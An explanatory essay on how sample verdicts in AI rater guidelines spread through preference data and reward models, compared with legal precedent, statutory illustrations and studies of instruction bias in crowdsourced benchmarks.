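# Worked examples in rater guidelines as precedent on contested political questions

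## What rater guidelines are and how their examples reach a chatbot

Rater guidelines are the written instructions that AI companies give to the people they pay to judge, compare or rewrite a chatbot's answers. These raters are also called annotators, labellers, reviewers or tutors. The guidelines contain general rules and often worked examples. Each example has a sample prompt and a sample answer, with a verdict such as "good" or "bad" and sometimes a reason. Companies use the ratings to train the chatbot or to measure how well it does.

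An invented page on gun policy might look like this:

- Rule: Be balanced on political topics. Do not preach.
- Sample prompt: Should my state ban semi-automatic rifles?
- Good answer: "Supporters of a ban point to mass shootings with these rifles. Opponents reply that handguns kill far more people, and that owners keep rifles for sport and self-defence."
- Bad answer: "Countries with strict gun laws have far fewer shootings. Whatever you decide, please think of the families who have lost a child."
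- Reason: The bad answer is preachy.

Gun policy is a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree because their values differ. A rater can't look up the right answer and has to rely on the page and a personal opinion. The page is less clear than it seems. The reason given for the second verdict is "preachy", which could refer to the closing plea or to the comparison with other countries, which leaves out the other side. Or a rater may conclude that the company doesn't want answers that lean towards gun control.

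These readings lead to different ratings of other answers. If the plea is the fault, an answer on abortion that ends by asking the user to think of the unborn child should lose marks too. If the one-sided comparison is the fault, the rifle answer is still bad without its last sentence. If the direction of the lean is the fault, an answer that argues just as hard for gun rights passes. A worked example's reach is the range of other prompts on which it changes ratings, and the page does not specify that range. Anyone who writes or studies such pages has to ask when a sample verdict applies to answers it does not mention.

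### From the page to the chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole path from written guidelines to trained model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors worked from written instructions. Suppose that those instructions had included the gun page.

A rater opens a new prompt about waiting periods for handguns and finds several answers from the model. In OpenAI's set-up, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The rater sees that one answer ends with a plea, remembers the page in the guidelines, and ranks that answer last.

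OpenAI then split each ranking into pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A single decision therefore makes the answer with the plea the rejected one in three to eight pairs. A collection of such pairs is called a preference dataset. OpenAI's covered about 33,000 training prompts. To save money, the company had a single rater judge most of the comparisons, so there was usually no second opinion to reveal an odd reading of the instructions.

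The company then trains a second language model, called the reward model, on the pairs until it tends to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. The guidelines are not used in this step. The reward model learns whatever features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, and it can then score answers on topics that no rater has covered. In the last step, the chatbot answers a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and the training adjusts the chatbot towards higher scores.

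The rater and then the reward model have now each extended the example to new cases. OpenAI openly relied on the reward model to do this. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company could not foresee every input, so it gave reviewers a few categories and some example inputs and left the model to generalise from their ratings.

One rater's quirks tend to average out among forty, but an interpretation that all forty took from the same guidelines does not. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgments of four fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the familiar ones. Most of what the models had learned was therefore common to the group, though the test can't separate the influence of the instructions from shared taste.

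The same paper suggests that an instruction to raters may have affected the chatbot's answers. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. Their suspicion concerned a general rule rather than a worked example, and they wrote that the effect of different instructions needed more study. But the good answer on the gun page could similarly teach a chatbot to list two sides where a plain fact would do.

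Not every rating influences a chatbot this way. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google told the Guardian in 2025 that its raters' scores help measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". An example in the guidelines for such ratings would affect the chatbot only indirectly, for instance if the company used the scores to choose between two versions.

### Why guidelines contain examples

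Rules alone leave too much open. OpenAI still has hundreds of contractors rating and critiquing ChatGPT's replies, and Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, quoted one of their instruction guides. It defines an excellent response as having a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two conscientious raters could disagree about what "appropriately" means. The limits on how ChatGPT may talk about itself are easier to apply, at least as retold in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, because they come with examples. ChatGPT may say "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...". From those two phrases a rater can work out what to do with "as a mother, I know". Raters need even more examples for "balanced" and "preachy", because people's sense of what is balanced depends on their own political views.

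Raters also have little time to reflect. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average times per task, and more than half of those found the times often too short for accurate work. One former worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce. But a rater with five minutes will find it quicker to match an answer against a sample than to work out what would make it balanced.

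Many raters may have no settled view to weigh against the sample answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from constructed ones, which raters form on the spot from whatever features stand out and which change with the context. It also allows for raters who have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. It is reasonable to infer that a sample answer read that morning would make some features stand out more than others.

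The benefit can be large. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They picked hard cases, on which earlier labellers had split two to one. Twenty people went by their personal feeling, twenty applied a short definition of hate speech, and twenty applied detailed guidelines.

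| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The short definition had no measurable effect, while the detailed guidelines led raters to agree almost unanimously on posts chosen for being divisive. Röttger and colleagues recommend that guidelines include explanations and illustrative examples, but they tested the guidelines as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the examples.

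Consistency among raters is useful because without it, a reward model has to learn from contradictory ratings, and users get answers that depend on who happened to rate what. But consistency doesn't prove that the ratings are good. *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an October 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that five people who follow the same incomplete rule will agree with each other and all be wrong. On a contested question, it isn't even clear what "wrong" would mean, and high agreement may show only that the raters have read the same guidelines.

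### How companies make the examples stick

When hiring raters for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues labelled a set of prompts and answers for sensitive content, including political content, and measured how often candidates agreed with their labels. They also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement on each test. A candidate with a different sense of what counts as politically sensitive would have been less likely to be hired.

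The screening probably had little effect on ratings of typical prompts in that project. A separate group of raters who never took the test agreed with each other 77% of the time, against 73% among the selected raters, and preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often. But few of the prompts were contested. Only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts were labelled as requests for a moral judgement.

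Companies check raters' work with gold questions, which are test items with answers fixed in advance. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) shows the method on a small scale. Each rater compared answers in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus for getting both right. The method made sense there because the other seven tasks also had fairly clear correct answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists known-answer tasks among the usual quality controls, along with retraining raters and filtering out poor data, but notes that preference data often has no true label to check against.

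Someone has to choose the correct rating for a gold question on gun policy. Suppose the company hides an item about concealed carry in the queue, with an answer that compares countries but contains no plea, and sets the correct rating as "bad". Raters who thought the example in the guidelines was bad because of its plea will fail, while those who thought the comparison was the fault will pass. The gold question settles how broadly the example applies, at least for raters who learn why they failed.

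Raters often don't learn how their work is judged. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of respondents called the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. One worker complained that work was rejected without explanation and asked how anyone could improve that way. Another described being required to reach 97% accuracy under guidelines that did not cover the range of answers to be rated. And 31% had been suspended, nearly always without pay. A rater in that position has good reason to mark down anything that resembles a bad example in the guidelines, whatever the example was meant to show, though this is an inference from the incentives and not a finding of the survey.

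Checks can also test whether raters are careful without testing their opinions. For the Community Alignment dataset, a 2025 collection of preferences, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests, which catch people who aren't reading. A queue of tasks moved on to the main phase only after raters had passed at least 85% of these tests. Raters also had to explain 28% of their later choices in writing, and the organisers audited samples of these explanations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones. A rater could hold any view on guns and still pass, provided the auditors judged only the reasoning.

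Audits can be large operations. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found OpenAI projects with more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. Employers have dismissed several contractors for using AI, and reviewers are told not to explain their suspicions to a rater because doing so would make AI use easier to hide. The rules Cox quotes concern AI use, so they don't show how reviewers treat disputed political ratings. The reviews also don't catch everyone. One contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose.

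### Whose view the rater applies

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rating task, descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, the organiser wants raters' own opinions, as in a study of what different people find hateful, so disagreement is information. In prescriptive annotation, the organiser wants raters to apply one view, set out in the guidelines, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. A social media company that trains a filter on its own content policy needs prescriptive ratings. Röttger and colleagues favour neither approach, but they urge organisers to choose one, because otherwise the dataset neither records the range of opinion nor applies one opinion consistently.

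Instructions for rating chatbots tend to mix the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Those for InstructGPT's final evaluation told raters to use their best judgement and, in borderline cases, to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which sounds descriptive. But they also contained rulings, such as that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise and not call the matter unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

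The Clinton example does no harm to anyone's values because it protects a fact, but the gun page has no such fact to protect. Suppose two raters, one for a rifle ban and one against, have only the rule "be balanced". The first considers the comparison with other countries fair evidence and the second considers it slanted, so their ratings differ and the dataset records their disagreement about balance. If the guidelines then add the bad example, and both raters take the comparison to be the fault, both mark it down, the first against their own judgement. The rule is as neutral as before and neither rater has changed their mind about guns, but the ratings now reflect the guideline author's view of balance, so the task has become prescriptive without anyone saying so.

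The hate speech experiment supports part of this argument. The group with the short definition was asked a prescriptive question, whether posts met the criteria for hate speech. Its members still disagreed about as much as the people who gave their personal feelings, and mostly about the same posts. The detailed guidance had a much larger effect than the form of the question, which made little difference. But no group received a personal question together with detailed guidance, which would be the closest match to a neutral task with a loaded example.

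In 2023 OpenAI told reviewers to "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" and not to favour any political group, and it called any bias that emerged anyway a bug. Good intentions do not guarantee neutrality, because someone still has to decide which topics are controversial, and guideline writers can do so incidentally when they write a worked example.

Röttger and colleagues note that descriptive ratings require dozens or even hundreds of raters per item to represent a population's views, and that an organiser can't readily tell a sincere minority opinion from a careless click. Prescriptive guidelines have another advantage, which is that outsiders can read them and object if the company publishes them. OpenAI released part of its guidelines on political topics in 2023, whereas the Project Lily guides were leaked. Even if guidelines were published in full, a member of the public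 who read the gun page would know only that its author disliked one answer about rifles, and would have to guess, as the raters do, what that meant for handguns or abortion.

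## How law lets an example bind later cases

Courts in England, the United States and other common law countries have long followed precedent. Once a court has settled a disputed point of law, later courts must follow its decision in any case that is the same in all relevant respects. No two cases are identical, so whether an earlier decision binds a later court depends on which respects are relevant. Lawyers have names for the steps in arguing that question, and philosophers of law have competing theories of the reasoning involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* surveys them.

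### The decision and its ground

One of the survey's examples concerns a trustee, a person who manages property on someone else's behalf. The trustee has the legal power to transfer the property but wrongly gives some of it to a recipient who acts in good faith and pays nothing. The rightful beneficiary sues to get it back and wins. The court rules that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust without paying for it must return it.

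That ruling is the ratio decidendi (Latin for "reason for deciding"), the only part of the judgment that binds later courts. If the judge adds that a buyer who paid a fair price could have kept the property, that remark is an obiter dictum ("something said in passing"), because nobody in the case had paid.

Now suppose that another recipient also paid nothing but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may distinguish the earlier case, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference. It might rule that a recipient who did not pay must return the property unless she has relied on the gift to her disadvantage. The new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and fit the earlier result. Overruling is more drastic because the court declares the earlier decision wrong and ends its force, normally for past events too. A court can distinguish a decision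 of any higher court but can't overrule it.

Raters are in a similar position to the junior court. They can't remove the example of a bad answer from the guidelines' page on guns, but they can conclude that the abortion answer they are rating differs from it in a way that matters.

Even a long judgment can leave the ratio unclear. In a famous case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held that the manufacturer could be liable although she had no contract with it. The ginger beer could be described as a drink, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure people if made carelessly. Each description would make the ruling cover a different range of cases, and lawyers choose between them by studying the court's reasoning. The last sentence of the bad answer on the gun page can also be described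 as a mention of dead children, an appeal to emotion, or an instruction on what to think about, but the only reasoning on the page is the word "preachy".

### Three accounts of what a past case settles

Suppose the gun page's author adds a note that names the closing plea as the bad answer's fault. Two features count against that answer, the plea and the one-sided comparison between countries. It also leaves the decision to the user ("Whatever you decide"), which counts in its favour. The verdict is "bad" and the ground is the plea.

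A rater then meets three answers on abortion. Each leaves the decision to the user and ends by asking the user to think of the unborn child. The first also contains a one-sided comparison between countries. The other two have no such comparison, and the last responds to a user who had asked for a moving end to a speech.

Under the rule account, defended by the legal philosophers Joseph Raz and Frederick Schauer, a court that decides a case lays down a rule for all cases of that type. Here the rule is that an answer with a closing plea is bad, so all the abortion answers are bad. The account has trouble with distinguishing, because rules are meant to treat similar cases alike despite small differences, and it is odd to let every junior court narrow a rule whenever it finds a new difference. Raz suggested something like allowing only changes that the earlier court would itself have made, and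 Schauer suggested a presumption against distinguishing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts in practice observe neither restriction.

Larry Alexander, a legal theorist who prefers the rule account, described the result model in 1989. Under this model, a past decision binds only in cases that are at least as strong for the winning side, regardless of its stated ground. A new case passes that test if it has every feature that favoured the winner and no extra feature that favours the loser. The abortion answer with both the plea and the comparison passes, so the rater must judge it bad. The answer with the plea alone is a weaker case for "bad", so the rater is free to judge it afresh.

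Grant Lamond, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry and so isn't a neutral guide to the rival views, holds that a court decides which reasons outweigh which in the case before it. Later courts must treat that weighing as correct. The philosopher John Horty has put a similar idea into formal logic. If a court decides for one side on ground *G*, although the case contained opposing features *H*, then *G* outranks *H* and any part of *H*. A later decision is acceptable as long as it doesn't reverse a ranking that earlier cases have fixed. The gun page fixes one ranking:

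closing plea > leaving the decision to the user

This means the rater must fail the answer that contains only the plea. The plea has already outweighed that answer's only merit, and the lack of a comparison doesn't help because the plea was sufficient under the stated ground. The rater may pass the speech, however, because the user requested it and the page's author never weighed such a request against a plea.

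| Answer on abortion | Rule account | Result model | Reasons account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plea and one-sided comparison | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Plea alone | Bad | Open | Bad |
| Plea alone, at the user's request | Bad, unless someone may amend the rule | Open | Open |

Without the note that names the ground for a verdict, the rule account has no rule to apply and the reasons account has no ranking of reasons. Only the result model still works, and it covers little more than near copies of the sample. Raters who apply the verdict more widely have supplied the ground themselves. Even the result model needs someone to list the sample's features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for a related view, on which only the facts necessary to the result bind later cases. A recipient who paid nothing also paid less than a reasonable price and less than the market price, and no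 one can tell from the result alone which of these facts mattered.

The table also rests on the assumption that moving from guns to abortion changes nothing. On the reasons account, a judge can't avoid following a precedent just by noting that the new dispute is about land and the old one was about jewellery. The difference has to provide a better argument against the earlier result than the earlier facts did. Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons, and there is more reason to doubt it on contested questions. A rater who opposes abortion may consider the unborn child the whole subject of the question, so that mentioning it is an argument and not a plea. A rater who supports a rifle ban may think the same about murdered children. Whether the change of topic is a relevant difference then depends on the rater's politics.

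A court can also argue by analogy from an earlier decision whose ratio doesn't cover the new case. The earlier decision then supports a similar result without compelling it. A sarcastic aside about gun owners contains no plea, but a rater could reasonably think it objectionable for a similar reason. A judge in that position would know that the precedent left the choice open, but a rater can't be sure of that.

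### Examples written into statutes

Courts decide disputes that have happened, whereas someone writing a worked example can invent both the prompt and the answer. Some legislators do the same. Thomas Babington Macaulay, the British politician and historian, led the commission that submitted a draft penal code for India in October 1837. The colonial government enacted it in 1860, and it came into force in 1862. Many of its definitions of offences come with "illustrations", short invented cases with a verdict. In one, A lays sticks and turf over a pit, intending to kill, and Z steps on it, falls in and dies. In another, A causes the death of a dangerously ill man by deliberately telling him upsetting news. In both cases, A has committed voluntary culpable homicide.

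The commissioners insisted in their letter that the illustrations "make nothing law which would not be law without them", but they also described the code as "at once a statute book and a collection of decided cases". They thought these cases better than judges' decisions because the people who decided them had made the law and knew what they meant by it. John Stuart Mill quoted the letter in an admiring 1838 review, which the Online Library of Liberty reproduces.

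The illustrations almost certainly added something to the law. The definition of homicide covered "any act" done with the intention of causing death. A judge could have doubted whether breaking bad news was such an act, but the illustration removed that doubt. The commissioners' claim that the illustrations added nothing was still plausible, because they had worked so hard on the definitions. *Jeremy Bentham and the Communication of Legal Authority* (Ollikainen-Read, 2025) explains that Macaulay accepted harsh and intricate wording for the sake of precision and used illustrations to help ordinary readers through it. He held that "a loosely worded law is no law". By that standard, "be balanced" is too vague to be a law, so an example attached to it has to supply much of its content.

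Macaulay's illustrations also show where a definition stops. Under the draft clause on attempted murder, a man who buys a spring gun to kill someone has not yet committed the offence, but he commits it when he sets the loaded gun in the victim's path. The two cases differ by a single step, so the reader can see that this step matters. The good and bad answers on the gun page differ in the plea, the comparison and the number of sides they present, so a reader could not tell from the pair alone which difference produced the verdict.

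An example can seem to conflict with its rule. In the Indian code, the illustrations are an integral part of the text, but the definition prevails if there is any ambiguity, according to Phillips in *The codification enterprise*. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British colonies, gave illustrations more weight in a dispute from the Straits Settlements, which included Singapore.

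A moneylender sued a young man, Mahomed Syedol Ariffin, for 29,521 dollars. Ariffin replied that he had been a minor when he signed the mortgages in 1912 and 1913. His evidence was a book in which his late father had recorded his date of birth as 17 September 1895. The local evidence law admitted statements by a dead person about "the existence of any relationship by blood, marriage, or adoption". An illustration in the same law treated a dead father's letter announcing a child's birth on a given date as relevant evidence, even though a date of birth is not obviously a statement about a relationship.

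The lower courts rejected the book. They preferred the narrower English rule on hearsay and concluded that the illustration did not illustrate the section. The Privy Council disagreed. Shaw (1916) wrote in *Mahomed Syedol Ariffin vs Yeoh Ooi Gark* that courts have a duty to accept illustrations, if they can, as "both of relevance and value in the construction of the text". They should never reject one because it doesn't fit ideas from another legal system, and should assume that an illustration contradicts its section only as "the very last resort of construction". The judges then reconciled the illustration with the section by reasoning that a blood relationship begins at birth, so a statement of when someone was born relates to the relationship's existence. They admitted the book and dismissed the moneylender's claim. The illustration described a letter rather than a book, but the judges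 did not treat the difference as important.

The lower courts discarded the illustration because it did not fit their settled view of what the law ought to be. A rater with firm views on gun policy could make the same mistake with a worked example. Under Shaw's method, the rater would first look for a meaning of "preachy" that makes sense of both the rule and the example's verdict.

Australia has had two rules for examples in statutes. Section 15AD of its Acts Interpretation Act applies when a federal statute includes an example of how a provision operates. In the version published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2009), the example was not exhaustive, and "if the example is inconsistent with the provision, the provision prevails". Parliament has since replaced the second part. In the December 2024 compilation of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* (Federal Register of Legislation,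 2024), an example is still not exhaustive, but it "may extend the operation of the provision". Under a similar Irish rule, reproduced by the information service Better Regulation, an example "may extend, but does not limit, the meaning of the provision".

These rules would lead to different ratings. Suppose the fault named on the gun page is the comparison between countries, not the plea. A rater thinks quoting a statistic can't be preaching in any normal sense of the word, so the example goes further than the rule. Under the Australian wording of 2009, the rule takes priority and the rater should not penalise other answers for a lopsided statistic. Under the present Australian wording, the example may stretch "do not preach" to cover such statistics. The word "may" leaves open how far, though under another section of the Act courts must prefer the interpretation that best achieves a statute's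 purpose. The Irish wording would also stop a rater from arguing that an answer without statistics can't be preachy because the fault in the example is a statistic.

### What rater guidelines leave out

A typical common law judgment sets out the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling and the outcome. A worked example includes the facts, as a prompt and an answer, and the outcome. It often omits the issue and the ruling, and gives only a word or two of reasoning, such as "preachy".

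Macaulay wanted more than this even for invented cases. Ollikainen-Read recounts that Macaulay told the commissioners to append notes explaining every provision whose reasons were not obvious, and to write separate notes if they disagreed. He also wanted judges' reasonable doubts about the wording to be referred from time to time to the legislature, which could settle them by adding an illustration. The notes were not included in the final code, but anyone who read the draft could learn the reasons for these provisions.

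Rater guidelines often provide no such record, and many are not public. A rater who thinks a sample verdict is politically slanted usually has nowhere to publish a dissent, and the next rater will not learn that anyone objected. InstructGPT's raters could at least raise hard cases with the researchers in a private chat room. That resembles Macaulay's plan for handling judges' doubts, except that his plan called for public amendments rather than private replies.

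Many guidelines also lack an equivalent of section 15AD. This matters less for a rule such as "do not claim to be a chef", where the example is unlikely to conflict with the text. On a contested question, the text may require neutrality while the samples favor one side, and a rater who notices has to guess which the company will enforce. Either version of the Australian section would reduce the guesswork, and a guideline writer could add one in a sentence.

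### Whether "precedent" is the right word

Unlike judges, raters don't resolve disputes between parties, and their ratings don't bind other raters. The guideline's author can also rewrite any example at any time, without a hearing and without explaining what was wrong with the old one. On this view, "precedent" makes the guideline sound more dignified and stable than it is, and "illustration" or simply "instruction" would be more accurate.

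The objection is partly correct. A single rater's verdict on an abortion answer is not a precedent for anyone, although some proposals would show raters similar past decisions. Only the worked example can serve as a precedent. Its author invents the case and decides it in advance, so it is closer to Macaulay's illustrations than to a court's decision.

The author's power to rewrite the guidelines is a weaker objection to treating worked examples as precedent, because the raters who apply the guidelines can't change them. Judges, similarly, must apply a statute until the legislature repeals it. Precedent can also exist outside courts. Many other institutions treat their past decisions as constraints, and OpenAI has compared its own rules to case law.

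Legal philosophers distinguish between theoretical and practical authority, and this distinction offers a more useful test. A past decision has theoretical authority if it is good evidence of the right answer. It has practical authority if later decision-makers must follow it even when they think it was wrong. Common law precedents have this stronger kind of authority. Raters who follow a worked example only when it persuades them are treating it as advice. They are treating it as a precedent in the strong sense if they mark down an abortion answer they consider perfectly fair because it resembles the example's bad answer about rifles.

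Guidelines may describe their examples as mere illustrations, but enforcement can push raters to treat them as binding. If a company checks raters' work with gold questions whose answers follow the examples, or suspends people whose ratings differ from a reviewer's, raters lose money by disagreeing with the examples. French law has a similar gap between theory and practice. Officially, French courts only apply the law and never make it. The law of civil wrongs rests on five fairly short articles of the Civil Code, and every judgment in the field must cite at least one. Yet lawyers in court regularly cite the vast body of past cases on those articles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that judges have in substance made part of this law.

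A company that tests only whether raters are paying attention does not make its examples binding, and one that never checks political items lets raters ignore the examples on guns. Where enforcement is strict, a worked example can bind more tightly than a court's precedent. A judge who distinguishes a case explains why, and a higher court can assess the explanation, but a rater who distinguishes the gun example often records only a rating. Raters who mark down every response that resembles the example, to be safe, give it a wider reach than any of the three legal accounts would allow.

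Correcting a bad example also takes more than rewriting it. A court's decision to overrule a precedent normally applies to the past as well, but when a company rewrites the gun page, the pairs that raters have already marked under the old version stay in the preference dataset unless someone removes them or has them rated again. A reward model trained on those pairs will keep scoring answers by the old page.

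## Question writers who copied the examples in their instructions

Legal theories describe how far an example should govern other cases. Researchers have measured how far examples actually spread when people write test questions for language models. The questions are about subjects such as football scores and treasure hunts, not contested political issues such as abortion, but the instructions and the finished questions are both available, so researchers can compare them.

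A benchmark is a set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, write the items for many benchmarks. The instructions they receive describe the kind of question wanted and give a few samples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks and found that the wording of the samples recurred throughout the data. They called this instruction bias.

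### Counting the copies

Parmar and colleagues read each benchmark's sample questions and noted any sequence of two or more words that appeared repeatedly. They merged sequences that were close in meaning or wording, and kept the most frequent one as the "dominant pattern". Then they searched the finished data for it.

The instructions for MC-TACO, a benchmark on common sense about time, gave writers three sample questions about duration. These asked how long Jack played basketball, how long he did his homework, and how long it took him to get a visa. All three contained "how long did". The researchers widened this pattern to include "how long was", "how long does" and similar forms, and found that it matched 87.6% of the benchmark's duration questions. Writers could have asked "For how much time" or "What is the duration of", but rarely did.

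On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of a benchmark's sample questions and about 60% of the collected items (59% in training sets and 62% in test sets). Parmar and colleagues consider this an underestimate because they counted only one pattern per benchmark and only its surface wording.

It could also be an overestimate, because some of these patterns are common in English questions anyway. In MultiRC, a reading benchmark, the pattern is "What" followed by a verb such as "is" or "was". It appears in one of the seven samples and 38% of the training questions, but writers don't need a sample to learn to write "What is". Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks with similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They compare QASC and HotpotQA, two benchmarks that require a reader to combine several facts. But the pattern they searched for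 in HotpotQA also covers questions that begin "What is", which is QASC's pattern, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

### How four samples became a majority

QUOREF tests whether a model can track who or what the words in a passage refer to. The instructions for its question writers contained 11 sample questions, four of which (36.4%) asked for a name, with openings such as "What is the name" or "What is the full name". In the finished benchmark, 11,052 of the 19,399 training questions (57%) and 1,451 of the 2,418 test questions (60%) did the same. One of these questions asks for the last name of a character who persuades some girls to join his search for treasure. The writer could have asked who persuaded the girls, or what they were looking for.

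If the writers had copied the samples in proportion, about 36% of their questions would have been name questions. They apparently preferred these samples to the other seven, perhaps because they are easy to imitate. A writer only has to pick a character, describe something the character did, and ask for the character's name. The study didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, an example's influence depends on how easy it is to imitate as well as on how often it appears.

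For four other benchmarks, the dominant pattern was also more common in the data than in the samples, although for ROPES this was true only of the training set. The instructions for these five benchmarks had an average of 12 samples, compared with 8.4 across all instruction sets in the study. Parmar and colleagues concluded that giving more examples does not necessarily weaken the effect.

This makes sense if the additional examples are alike. CLARIQ, a collection of clarifying questions, had 18 examples, of which 13 used "Are you", "Would you" or "Do you". Someone who has read 13 such questions has more reason to think the researchers want them than someone who has read three. Still, the 14 benchmarks differ in many ways besides the number of examples. WinoGrande had the most examples, 19, and its pattern was less common in the data than in the instructions.

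An earlier experiment by Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, is more informative because it changed the examples and kept the task the same. Crowdworkers reworded questions about university courses. The researchers collected 200 paraphrases for each set of examples and scored how far the wording departed from the original, with higher scores for greater changes.

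| Samples shown | Change in wording | Correct paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 84% |
| Two that only replaced words | 55 | 90% |
| One that replaced words, one that changed the sentence structure | 58 | 89% |
| Two that did both | 68 | 74% |

Workers shown timid samples wrote timid paraphrases, and workers shown bold samples wrote bolder ones with more mistakes. Both groups saw two samples, so the difference came from the samples' content. The researchers compared each group with the one shown the boldest samples, not with the group shown none, so it is uncertain whether bold samples work better than none. The 2024 paper *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* summarises further crowdsourcing studies in which workers wrote more varied paraphrases after seeing the most unusual ones by earlier workers. Examples that differ in the right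 respects can therefore make what people write more varied.

### Ten students, with and without examples

Parmar and colleagues ran a small survey to find out how people write questions when they have no examples to copy. They asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, based on the instructions for MC-TACO's duration questions and for QUOREF. One version of the instructions included the examples and the other left them out.

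| | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" questions (MC-TACO) | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" questions (QUOREF) | 32% | 8% |
| Distinct patterns (MC-TACO) | 4 | 10 |
| Distinct patterns (QUOREF) | 5 | 9 |

This is the study's only direct evidence that the samples caused the repetition. The percentages fit 50 questions per version of each task, which suggests that all ten students wrote for both versions. A standard 95% interval for the rise in "how long" questions would run from about 11 to 49 percentage points, but it assumes that the questions are independent, and they aren't, because people have habits in how they word questions. The whole difference is 15 questions, which three students could produce by each writing "how long" five times in one version and never in the other.

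The survey is decent evidence that samples narrow what people write, since the results agree across both tasks and both measures. It is poor evidence of how much they do so. Graduate students in the field may also behave differently from crowdworkers who are paid by the task. Even without samples, "how long" was a common way to ask about duration (38%, compared with 68% with samples), so the instructions can't account for all of its 87.6% share in MC-TACO.

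Older laboratory experiments with more participants found an effect in the same direction. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked students to draw animals for an imaginary planet. Some first looked at three sample creatures for 90 seconds, each with four legs, antennae and a tail. In the first experiment, with 94 students, these features appeared on average in 24% of the drawings by students who had seen the samples and 11% of the other drawings. In the second, a delay of 23 minutes did not significantly weaken the effect.

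The third experiment tested whether students copied the samples only to please the researchers. One group was told that examples restrict creativity and was asked to draw creatures as different as possible from the samples. Their drawings had the samples' features 33% of the time, compared with 16% for students who had seen no samples. Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional. They also describe an earlier study in which designers reproduced features of an example after being told not to use them. This suggests a problem with including bad answers in guidelines, since raters read the phrases to avoid just before writing a better answer. However, drawing a creature is very different from answering a question about abortion, and no one in these experiments lost pay for mistakes.

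### Instructions that change content

In the MC-TACO and QUOREF comparisons, question writers copied the wording of the examples. Hansen and Søgaard (2021) had found similar copying in conversations a year before the Parmar study, in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*. In one dataset, people playing a digital assistant asked users about films. Their guidelines used forms of "like" 20 times in 324 words. The assistants used the word in their opening turn in 72% of the dialogues, and 58% of the users then used it in reply.

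Another of their datasets had two versions of the guidelines, which listed the details of a cinema booking in different orders. Assistants mentioned the film before the city in 75% of dialogues when the guidelines listed the film first, and in 57% when the guidelines listed the city first. But assistants named the city before the cinema about nine times in ten under both versions, although the second version apparently listed the cinema before the city. The guidelines affected the order people used when either order was natural, but had almost no effect when people already had a strong habit.

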